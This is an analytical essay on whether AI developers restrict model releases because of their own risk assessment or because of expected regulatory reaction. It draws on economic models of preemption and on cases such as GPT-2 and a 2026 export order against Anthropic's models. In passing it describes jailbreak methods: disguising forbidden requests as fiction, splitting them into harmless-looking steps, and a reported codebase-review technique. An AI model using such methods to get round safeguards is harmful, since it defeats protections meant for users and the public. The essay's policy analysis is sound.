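# Why AI developers restrict their models: risk assessment or expected regulatory reaction

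## What deployment restrictions are and why a firm may impose them

A deployment restriction is a limit an AI developer sets on who may use its model, where, or for what. The strictest form is not releasing the model at all. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants) often impose such limits, usually citing safety. But a restriction can also protect a firm from a new law, a lawsuit or a public outcry, and it looks much the same from outside whichever concern led to it.

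A restriction is risk-driven if the developer would have imposed it in about the same form even if it had expected no reaction from regulators, courts, politicians or the public. It is reaction-driven if the developer would not have imposed it without expecting such a reaction.

### Kinds of restriction

- Withheld release: OpenAI kept the full version of its text generator GPT-2 to itself for nine months in 2019.
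- Limited access, meaning release to selected customers or partners instead of the public: Google did this with its model Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), and opened it to everyone on 13 October, as Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced.
- Blocked requests: Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Anthropic lifts some safeguards for Mythos and keeps them on Fable, the version for the public, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.
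- Excluded countries: OpenAI's first preview of its GPT-5.6 models, in June 2026, admitted only partners based in the United States, though their overseas staff could take part, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*.
- Age limits: a companion-chatbot service may admit adults only, or give minors a narrower product.
- Contractual bans on uses: Meta offered its Llama 2 models for research and business in 2023 but required users to accept a policy against unlawful uses, according to *Llama 2* (2023), the paper that came with them.

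Some of these limits are much easier to enforce than others. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests and cut off a customer. Once it releases the weights (the numbers learned in training, which a user needs to run the model), it has little besides the contract to enforce its limits. A developer that withholds the weights may still lose control of them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that in 2022 Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, and that the weights leaked 12 days later.

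### Frameworks, thresholds, cards, classifiers and jailbreaks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Such a policy lists areas of concern, such as cyberattacks, and sets capability thresholds, which are the levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. Because the developer wrote the policy before testing the model, outsiders can compare a later restriction with the policy, though the developer is also free to rewrite it.

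A developer reports the test results in a system card, a document published with the model that also describes its risks and safeguards. The card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is 244 pages long, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. A system card is the best public record of what a developer claims to have found.

Developers usually block requests with a safeguard classifier, a program that detects forbidden requests or answers and blocks or redirects them. A typical classifier gives each text a score and acts when the score passes a cut-off. A lower cut-off stops more misuse but also more harmless work, so the developer has to decide how many innocent users it will turn away. It may lower the cut-off because it fears harm or because it fears bad publicity.

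A jailbreak is a way of phrasing or arranging requests that gets around a model's safeguards. A user might present a forbidden question as part of a novel, or split it into steps that each look harmless. A developer that doubts its classifiers can stop jailbreaks has a reason to prefer limited access, because it then knows who its customers are.

### Four motives

Developers usually say they restrict a model because they expect that criminals, careless users or the model itself would otherwise hurt people outside the firm. A firm may also restrict a model in its own interest, to prevent a reaction its managers expect, such as a hearing, a ban, a lawsuit or a boycott.

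A firm must obey a government order to restrict a model, whether or not it thinks the model is dangerous. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control order that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could not reliably comply for foreign nationals alone, and it switched both models off for everyone. Gold (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, points out that this order came from the Commerce Department, whereas OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 after a request from the White House. A request falls between an order and an expected reaction, because the firm may refuse but has to guess how the government would react if it did.

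Commercial advantage is the motive firms are least likely to volunteer. A restriction can save scarce computing capacity, favour valued customers, or advertise the model as too powerful for general sale. The money at stake is large. The New Indian Express reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed confidential papers for stock market listings at valuations near $1 trillion.

### Risk to society and risk to the institution

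Earlier research on regulation also distinguished harm to others from an expected reaction. Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell (2006), in *A theory of risk colonization*, separated societal risks, which threaten members of society and their environment, from institutional risks, which threaten regulatory organisations or the legitimacy of their rules and methods. Their distinction concerned regulators, so applying it to AI developers extends it. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network, the damage to the hospital falls under societal risk, while the inquiry, lawsuit and lost contracts that follow for the developer fall under institutional risk.

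Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, had already described something similar inside private firms. In *The Risk Management of Everything*, Power (2004) distinguished an auditor's primary risk, that a client's financial statements are materially wrong, from the secondary risk that the auditor loses money or reputation. He argued that organisations were spending more and more effort on secondary risk, and his examples include accountants who report suspected money laundering mainly to protect themselves.

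Reducing one of the two risks can increase the other. In 1995 the oil company Shell planned to sink Brent Spar, a disused installation, in the sea. According to Power, calculations had shown that this would do the least environmental harm, but campaigners organised a boycott of Shell's petrol stations and the company lost money. In a smaller case, described in Rothstein's LSE magazine article *Colonised by Risk* (2006), local authorities took down hanging flower baskets that had caused no accidents. Rothstein also acknowledges that the fear of blame can improve the handling of societal risk, for instance by making regulators decide more carefully.

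Power concedes that primary and secondary risk may be the same thing for a company whose main asset is its reputation, which would undermine the distinction between them. An AI developer that depends on its customers' trust could make this argument. Power answers that the individuals inside an organisation still act to escape blame. Also, a harm that nobody traces to the developer does great damage to society but none to the developer, so the two risks stay separate whenever blame and damage fall on different parties.

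Power also observed that organisations inflate imagined legal risks through their internal procedures. A firm may therefore restrict a model because it expects a regulatory reaction, even if no regulator has planned one.

### The counterfactual test

To find out which motive led to a restriction, one can apply a counterfactual test and consider whether the restriction would remain if only one motive were present. In the first case, the developer's managers believe the model is dangerous but know that no regulator, court, politician or member of the public would respond. In the second, they think the model is harmless, but outsiders are still nervous about it. The restriction might remain in both cases, only the first, only the second, or neither.

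| | Would remain without the belief in danger | Would fall without the belief in danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Would remain without the expected reaction** | Either motive enough | Risk-driven |
| **Would fall without the expected reaction** | Reaction-driven | Both needed |

To see how the four results come about, suppose that a restriction costs the firm 10 units in lost sales, and that the firm restricts when preventing the harm and avoiding the reaction are together worth at least 10 units to it.

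- With 12 for harm and 3 for reaction, the restriction is risk-driven.
- With 3 for harm and 12 for reaction, it is reaction-driven.
- With 12 for each, either motive is enough.
- With 6 for each, both are needed, because neither reaches 10 alone.

Strictly, a restriction that either motive alone would justify also counts as risk-driven, and one that requires both motives counts as reaction-driven. These two kinds have their own cells because they respond differently when circumstances change.

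The test can misclassify a restriction that a government order or a commercial motive would sustain on its own. Such a restriction would remain if either the risk assessment or the expected regulatory reaction were removed, so it would be classified as "either motive enough", even though neither of those motives may have mattered. An analyst has to rule out government orders and commercial motives first, or at least hold them fixed.

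In real cases, a motive is seldom completely absent. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the GPT-5.6 models, did not cross its own risk threshold, yet only about 20 government-approved customers received it at first, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Some belief in danger remained, since OpenAI also justified a phased release by saying that unforeseen risks might arise when people combine the model with other tools.

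Knowing which cell a restriction falls in helps predict when the developer will lift it. A restriction motivated by risk should end when safeguards improve, test results are reassuring, or rival models make holding back pointless, while one motivated by expected regulatory reaction should end when the politics change, even if the model is no safer. If the restriction depends on both motives, it ends when either disappears, which makes this the most fragile of the four cases. If either motive is enough to sustain it, the restriction lasts until both disappear.

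A firm's reason for restricting a model affects how much harm the restriction prevents. Staff who worry about harm will target the misuse they think is most damaging, though they may judge this wrongly. If they worry instead about how outsiders will react, they will target whatever outsiders would notice and blame on the firm. Restrictions chosen this way reduce harm when outsiders fear the right things, but do little about damage that is hard to see or trace.

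For lawmakers, what a binding rule would add depends on why a firm restricts its model. If the firm does so because of its own risk assessment, a rule requiring the same restriction changes little at that firm, though it also binds less careful competitors. If the firm does so because it expects regulators to react, or only because both motives are present, the restriction depends on a threat of regulation that may fade. A rule would replace that threat with a lasting duty.

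### GPT-2, 2019

Writers on withheld models still refer to GPT-2, as The Decoder did when Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in the post *Better language models and their implications*. GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of Internet text, and it could write several fairly coherent paragraphs on a given theme. OpenAI released a much smaller version, some sampling code and a technical paper, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset.

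The post listed the misuses that OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, but expected that withholding it would limit who could do so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish.

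CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, later recalled that many machine-learning researchers saw the step as a bid for media attention, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed it. François Chollet, who founded the software library Keras, called it a fear-mongering publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. The researcher Matt Gardner complained, in comments reproduced by The Next Web, that journalists had received early access under an embargo while no researcher he knew of had seen the large model. The digital-rights group EFF objected to hints of danger without evidence. But in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern who had worked on similar systems disclosed that connection and described being shocked by the quality of the model's text.

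In May OpenAI moved from refusing to release the full GPT-2 model to a staged release, in which a developer publishes increasingly large versions and studies the effects of each before releasing the next. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI released versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and finally the full model. During this period, four research institutions studied possible misuse, detection and bias. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of its texts, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72 for the next largest version, so the last step added little credibility. OpenAI monitored public forums and found discussion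 of misuse but no evidence that anyone was building a tool for it.

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated an open version of it, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model hindered work on countermeasures more than it hindered replication (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). On 5 November 2019 (Synced, *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model*, 2019), OpenAI published the full model with its code and weights, and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

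No government had ordered OpenAI to hold back GPT-2, and critics accused it of seeking publicity, not of avoiding regulation. The two competing explanations are therefore concern about harm to others and commercial advantage. The embargo fits the publicity explanation well. The misuses named in advance, the outside studies and the staged release fit a real concern about harm better, although a firm seeking attention might have done the same. On balance, concern about risk seems to have driven the February decision, with publicity as a foreseeable by-product.

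OpenAI's wish to set a precedent explains the last months of the delay better than the danger of GPT-2 does. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that other developers had released larger language models since August, and said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. Jack Clark, then its policy director, had given MIT Technology Review a similar reason in August, saying that the field needed historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was producing one. The counterfactual test can therefore give different answers for the same restriction at different dates.

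## How an expected reaction changes the decision to restrict

In the earlier example of a restriction that cost 10 units, single numbers stood for the value of preventing harm and of avoiding a reaction. Breaking each of them into its parts gives a more precise rule. A developer restricts a model when

aD + qK > B

- B is the profit from unrestricted deployment, which the firm gives up by restricting.
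- D is the expected harm to other people that the restriction prevents, expressed in money.
- a is the share of that harm that the firm bears or cares about. If a is 0.3, managers treat 100 units of harm to others like a loss of 30 to the firm.
- q is the reduction in the probability of a reaction. A restriction that lowers the chance of a ban from 40% to 10% has a q of 0.3.
- K is what the reaction would cost the firm.

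The reaction need not be a new law. Innes and Sam (2008) list tighter standards, liability, boycotts and inspections among the things a company may hope to avoid by voluntarily cutting pollution. Damages awarded by a court belong in K, not in aD, so that they are counted only once.

q can be small even when a reaction is almost certain. If legislators will pass a law whatever the firm does, restricting the model changes nothing and q is zero. It can even be negative, because a firm that calls its own model too dangerous to sell may convince legislators that they need a law.

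The numbers below are illustrative, with B = 100 throughout. Each row falls in a different cell of the counterfactual table.

| a | D | q | K | aD | qK | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 400 | 0.1 | 500 | 120 | 50 | 170 | Risk-driven |
| 0.1 | 200 | 0.3 | 400 | 20 | 120 | 140 | Reaction-driven |
| 0.3 | 400 | 0.3 | 400 | 120 | 120 | 240 | Either motive enough |
| 0.3 | 200 | 0.1 | 500 | 60 | 50 | 110 | Both needed |

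A restriction can move from one cell to another without any visible change. Suppose the risk-driven firm improves its safeguards and halves D from 400 to 200. Its aD falls to 60, which no longer justifies the restriction by itself, but the expected reaction adds 50, which keeps the sum above 100. The firm therefore keeps restricting, now because of both motives together. It stops only when D falls below about 167.

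The expected reaction can also change the form of a restriction. Suppose a firm can either add a safeguard classifier, with aD = 55, qK = 20 and B = 30, or limit access to selected customers, with aD = 60, qK = 110 and B = 100. Without the expected reaction, the classifier is worth 25 to the firm and limited access is worth −40. With it, the classifier is worth 45 and limited access 70. The firm would have restricted its model anyway, but it chose limited access because of the expected reaction. A restriction therefore counts as risk-driven only if the firm would have imposed it in about the same form without the expected reaction.

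### Visible and hidden harms

Outsiders can only react to a harm they notice and trace to the firm. Let v be the probability that they notice and trace it, and r the probability that they then react. If a restriction prevents the harm completely, q equals v times r. Suppose a = 0.3, r = 0.5, K = 300 and B = 100, and that B also covers everything society loses through the restriction. Restricting is then worthwhile for society whenever D is above 100.

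| Harm | D | v | aD | qK | Sum | What the firm does | What would be best for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor but visible | 20 | 0.8 | 6 | 120 | 126 | Restricts | No restriction |
| Serious but hidden | 300 | 0.05 | 90 | 7.5 | 97.5 | Does not restrict | Restriction |

A minor harm can be more visible than a serious one. Anyone can post a screenshot of a chatbot's rude answer about a politician, but victims of fraud may never learn that the swindler used a model.

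With these numbers, the firm restricts when D exceeds (100 − 150v) / 0.3. If nobody would notice the harm, this threshold is 333. It falls by 50 for each additional ten percentage points of visibility and equals society's threshold of 100 when v is about 0.47. The firm restricts too little when visibility is lower than that and too much when it is higher.

If a firm cared about others' losses as much as its own, *a* would equal 1. Its bar for hidden harms would then be exactly 100, so it would no longer neglect them. But it would still restrict too much over minor visible harms, because it would add the expected reaction to a harm it already counted in full.

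The example also assumes that K is the same for a minor harm as for a serious one, which is often untrue.

### When the expected reaction tracks real harm

Liability and regulation exist to make firms account for harm to others. A firm that restricts a model because it fears a lawsuit may therefore be responding to a real risk, as the law intended. This is the main objection to treating risk assessment and expected regulatory reaction as competing motives, and it is correct under some conditions.

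Without liability, a firm with a = 0.3, B = 100 and D = 200 counts only 60 of the harm and does not restrict its model, although a restriction would prevent twice as much harm as it costs. If a court would certainly make the firm pay for the other 140, the firm counts the full 200 and restricts. If D were only 80, the firm would count 24 in harm and 56 in liability, a total of 80, and would rightly leave the model unrestricted. Perfect liability, which is certain and covers all the harm the firm would otherwise ignore, makes the firm restrict exactly when D exceeds B.

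An expected reaction leads a firm to restrict when it should only if the cost of the reaction rises with the harm, the victims can find out who caused it, and the firm can pay. If only half of the victims sue successfully, the firm counts a harm of 120 as 36 + 42 = 78 and does not restrict when it should. A court could correct this by doubling the damages, but that would not help if the firm is too small to pay them. If an accident would do damage of 5,000 and the firm is worth 1,000, its owners can lose no more than 1,000, so liability gives them no reason to guard against the remaining 4,000.

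Liability can also make people too careful, as in defensive medicine, where doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Political reactions are less closely tied to harm, because a frightening story can lead to a hearing or a ban before anyone has measured the damage. They can even favour the more harmful option, as in the Brent Spar case.

The counterfactual test, whether managers would still restrict a model they thought harmless, can separate these situations. If lawsuits would follow only real harm, managers who thought the model harmless would expect none, so they would not restrict it. Such a restriction can be driven by risk alone or need both motives, but it cannot depend on the expected reaction alone. If managers would still restrict the model, they must be responding to an expected reaction that does not depend on actual harm, such as public fear or a regulator's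 mistake.

Changes in the law can alter which harms a developer considers when deciding whether to restrict a model. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers of the most advanced models could opt in to oversight by private bodies that the government authorises. In return, they would be protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people one has wrongfully injured) when customers misuse their models. A developer that opted in would worry about losing this protection instead of about those lawsuits, so its restrictions would reflect real harm only as accurately as its overseers judged it.

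### How voluntary restraint can preempt a law

Preemptive self-regulation is voluntary restraint meant to make a binding rule less likely or milder. Most of the economic theory about it comes from research on pollution. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue that consumers will push for a law only if it would benefit them by more than the cost of organising and campaigning. Companies can therefore keep them out of politics by voluntarily giving them part of what they want, because a law would then bring too little further benefit to justify a campaign.

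Here the companies discourage their opponents by making them better off, whereas a company usually keeps a competitor out of its market by making the competitor worse off if it enters. The companies also gain, because the restraint they volunteer is weaker than the law would have been.

*Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) puts the argument into a simple model. An industry chooses a level of voluntary restraint V, which costs it V² and gives an environmental group a benefit of V. If the group campaigns, it pays a fixed cost c, and the regulator proposes a mandatory level M = 1/2, which maximises benefits minus costs. The proposal passes with probability p.

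1. If the group campaigns, it expects to gain p(M − V), because the law would raise restraint from V to M.
2. It stays out of politics if this gain is no larger than c.
3. The industry can therefore prevent the campaign by choosing V = M − c/p.
4. This costs the industry V². If it does nothing and lets the group campaign, it expects to pay pM².
5. The industry preempts the law when V² is less than pM².

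The table applies these steps with an illustrative campaign cost of 0.05.

| Chance that the law passes | Restraint needed to preempt it | Cost of preempting | Expected cost of doing nothing | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing, since no group would campaign |
| 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.028 | 0.038 | Preempts |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.125 | Takes its chances |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.198 | 0.225 | Preempts |

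A more likely law can thus increase or reduce voluntary restraint. When the law has little chance of passing, a small concession is enough to satisfy the group. When it is almost certain to pass, the industry saves money by voluntarily doing slightly less than the law would require. In between, the group demands a lot and the industry still has a fair chance of avoiding the law, so it volunteers nothing. This goes against the common view that voluntary measures work best under a strong threat, which *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) attributes to several scholars.

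The industry does not know what a campaign would cost its opponents. Lyon and Maxwell show that this uncertainty can also raise or lower restraint. Restraint rises when the industry does enough to satisfy even an opponent that can campaign cheaply. Suppose the law would pass with a probability of 0.9 and the campaign cost is equally likely to be low, medium or high. The industry will then do enough to deter a campaign at any of the three costs if the low and high costs are within 30% of the medium one. Lyon and Maxwell offer this as an explanation for why American companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions while the Bush administration rejected mandatory limits. By the same reasoning, an AI developer may restrict a model to preempt a law even if no bill is pending.

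### Negotiating under a threat

Sometimes the firm bargains with the regulator directly. Segerson and Miceli (1998) modelled this in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. As Segerson and Wu (2006) describe the model, a regulator negotiates with a single firm or an industry representative over how much pollution to cut. Both sides know that legislation may follow if they fail to agree.

The threat of a law determines how much the firm will concede. For example, if a law would cost the firm 100 and has a 40% chance of passing, the firm should accept any agreement that costs it less than 40. If the chance rises to 80%, that limit rises to 80. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), the working paper that preceded the article, found that with one firm there is always an agreement that benefits both sides. A more likely law generally leads to larger cuts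 in pollution, and if the law is likely enough, the agreement may, but need not, reach the best level for society.

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, by contrast, an industry facing a 0.5 probability of a law volunteers no restraint, because it has to satisfy an environmental group rather than a regulator. With the model's numbers, the industry would accept a restraint of up to 0.35 to remove the threat, but the group insists on 0.40 because it does not care what restraint costs the industry. A regulator that counts those costs would settle for anything above 0.15, so the industry could reach a bargain with it.

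AI developers deal with both governments and the public. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 after a request from the White House, the government could tell the company what it wanted. A developer that restricts a model to prevent a public campaign has to guess what would be enough, and may either restrict the model more than necessary or decide that no concession it could accept would work.

When several firms face the threat of regulation, each has an incentive to let the others do what is needed to prevent it. Segerson and Miceli found that such free-riding can make an agreement less likely. But Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that had to meet a joint emissions target or face a tax, and found that some firms still had a reason to take part even though others would benefit without contributing.

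Activists can respond to preemption too. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a firm that faces an active regulator and regulates itself to preempt public rules, while activists start and continue boycotts to make such rules more likely. Self-regulation saves administrative costs in the model but causes delays. A restriction may therefore postpone a law without removing the pressure for one.

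Innes and Sam mention that a company may also cut pollution to bring about tighter standards, which raise its rivals' costs. A developer that already has expensive safeguards could similarly hope that its restrictions become the legal minimum. It would be acting with regulators in mind, but hoping for the stricter rules that a preempting firm tries to avoid.

### Evidence that restraint responds to threats, and that it works

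The evidence on preemption concerns both whether companies restrain themselves more when a law is more likely and whether their restraint weakens the demand for a law.

Maxwell and colleagues used data on releases of toxic chemicals to test whether the threat of regulation changes what companies do. They could not observe the threat directly, so they used membership in conservation groups as a stand-in, reasoning that more members make a campaign easier to organise. Companies reduced their toxic releases where membership rose. This fits the theory, but conservation-group members are also customers, neighbours and employees, so companies may have cut their releases partly to please them, and not only to avoid a law.

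*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on whether companies' voluntary environmental programmes weaken demand for regulation among voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

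These findings are more useful than an ordinary opinion poll because the participants included officials and activists, who write rules and organise campaigns. The experiments also support a causal claim better than the toxic-release data do. But a response in an experiment has no real consequences, while a real official decides after months of lobbying and news coverage. The experiments also cannot show why any particular company restrained itself. They show that preemption can work, and the toxic-release data suggest that companies use it.

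### How far this applies to AI developers

The pollution models leave out a firm's own concern about harm. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, the industry's profit depends only on what restraint costs it, so a in the decision rule is zero and the industry would restrain itself only under threat. Such models assume that every voluntary measure is driven by the expected reaction. They show that a selfish firm could have good reason to restrict its product, but not whether an AI developer that did so was selfish. Some AI developers employ people who joined because they worry about the technology, and for those firms a is probably well above zero.

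The small number of leading developers fits the theory of preemption better. Ball points out that only a few firms build the most advanced systems and that others are likely to follow their practices. A few firms can monitor each other more easily than hundreds of chemical plants can, and can more easily achieve the full participation that mattered in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues. But Ball warns that firms that share safety information directly may break antitrust law, so they may need a government or another third party to coordinate them. A single developer outside the arrangement could also cause a scandal that leads to a law restricting all developers.

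The sequence of events in the United States is compatible with preemption. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recounts that several developers made voluntary safety commitments after hearings in Congress and a meeting at the White House. However, developers that were worried about danger might have signed at the same time simply because someone asked them to. In the European Union, the AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A restriction there comes too late to preempt the Act, but it could still influence how strictly officials enforce it.

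The theory assumes that outsiders can measure what a firm has done, as a regulator can by counting tonnes of a toxic chemical. This assumption fits AI badly, because nobody can count the cyberattacks that a classifier prevented. Schuett and colleagues assume in their recommendations that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. When outsiders cannot measure protection well, it is cheaper to preempt a law with something that merely looks protective. In the example with a 90% chance of a law, the industry has to offer a restraint of 0.44, at a cost of 0.198. If outsiders believe that a measure is twice as protective as it is, a real restraint of 0.22 is enough, at a quarter of the cost.

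Lyon and Maxwell also assume that the industry cannot undo its voluntary measures. This is reasonable for a filter built into a factory, but an AI developer can change a classifier's cut-off or admit new customers within a day. Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to everyone less than two weeks after limiting access. Campaigners who know a developer can lift its restriction next month have less reason to give up their demand for a law. A developer that wants to preempt a law must therefore keep the restriction for as long as the threat of one lasts, or make a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.

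## Step 1: find out whether a government ordered or requested the restriction

An analyst should first look for a government order or request, because the counterfactual test can misclassify a restriction that a government brought about. Without this step, the analyst may attribute the restriction to a concern about risk, or a fear of regulation, that the firm never had.

Press accounts often fail to distinguish between orders, requests and expected reactions. *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5*, an article on Lowyat.NET, describes the White House's request about GPT-5.6 as a directive "ordering" OpenAI to limit access. OpenAI called it a request, as did Gold (2026) of CNN in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. A reader who relied on the Lowyat.NET article would conclude that OpenAI had no choice.

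### The scale from order to silence

| What the government did | May the firm refuse? | Documents that establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal order | Only by challenging it in court | The order itself, naming a law and a penalty; an official's confirmation; court filings |
| Request | Yes, without a legal penalty | The firm's announcement or staff memo; confirmation from the office that asked |
| Informal objection | Yes | Usually press reports citing officials, best checked against the firm's reply |
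| Silence | There is nothing to refuse | None can prove it, though testimony and later disclosures can make it likely |

A government can order a restriction without publishing the order. According to the legal website Just Security, the US Commerce Department may privately "inform" a company that it needs an export licence. The department has regularly sent such "is-informed" letters to semiconductor exporters. The absence of a published order is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

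A firm's claim that the government asked for a restriction needs some checking, because it leads customers annoyed by a delay to blame the government instead of the firm. But inventing a request would be risky, since officials could deny it. Anonymous officials are harder to hold to account for what they say, and they may want to make the government look reasonable. The best evidence is a letter that reporters have seen and both sides acknowledge.

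The analyst should also date each finding, because the government's part can change within days.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on 9 June 2026, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes from a copy of the letter. Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving access "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

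The requirement also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because export law can treat sharing a controlled technology with them as an export.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence for exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm considers this use of the law new in several ways. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also treated remote use of the model as an export, although three advisory opinions on the department's website, from 2009 to 2014,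 suggested that such use was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

Other lawyers were divided. A post on the Harvard Law Review blog called it odd that the department had cited a rule about particular countries to restrict every foreign national. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. The dispute matters little for this step, because an order binds the firm when it arrives, even if a court might later strike it down.

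#### Why Anthropic disabled the models for everyone

According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that customers had built the models into their own software, so a foreign employee could reach Fable 5 without logging in to Anthropic.

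Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew Americans would lose access too and used export controls to take Fable 5 off the market altogether. Transformer also relays a remark that fits this reading, in which an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

The same official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. If so, the government moved from a request to an order within days, and Anthropic released the models against the government's wishes. Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether anyone had sought a voluntary pause, and when, in a letter they signed on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Anthropic did not mention such a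 request in its public statement on the day of the order.

#### Anthropic's objection

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that it would comply with the directive but disagreed with it. The company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, and said they had given it only verbal evidence of one. The technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same weaknesses, and that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases by leading developers. It did support a government power to block unsafe models if the process was transparent, fair and set out in law.

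Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the problem small. Its objection is still good evidence about its motive, because the company had put Fable 5 on general sale three days earlier and wanted it back on sale. The order explains the shutdown of 12 June, rather than Anthropic's own view of the danger or a guess about regulators.

#### How each model returned

The government restored access to Mythos 5 first. In a letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that about 100 organisations regained access. Fable 5 remained restricted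 for four more days.

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Lutnick relied on Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how to release current and future models, and disclose malicious use. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed.

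Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that the partners could test them before a broad release. A later delay in releasing such a model may stem from that promise.

#### Whether the safeguards changed

Anthropic did change Fable 5's safeguards. It trained a new classifier to block the technique that Amazon researchers had discovered and that had alarmed the government. By Anthropic's account, the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

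The record for Mythos 5 is less detailed. Lutnick wrote on 26 June that appropriate safeguards were in place, but Axios noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the concerns. Anthropic's account of the new classifier covers only Fable 5.

The order thus continued to affect Fable 5 after it formally ended. Anthropic would likely have made some repair anyway, since it had said that it would keep updating its classifiers as it learned of new jailbreaks. But its tests had found that eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working exploit in Amazon's report, and it described the newly blocked behaviour as routine defensive work. If Anthropic believed this, it had little reason of its own to accept more false alarms. Government pressure probably explains much of the repair's speed and strictness.

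### Security concern or hostility to the firm

Some observers accepted the government's stated security concern as its reason for acting, while others suspected hostility to Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) described "bad blood" between the two sides. The publication Transformer said it was hard to distinguish concern about safety from an attempt to crush a disliked company.

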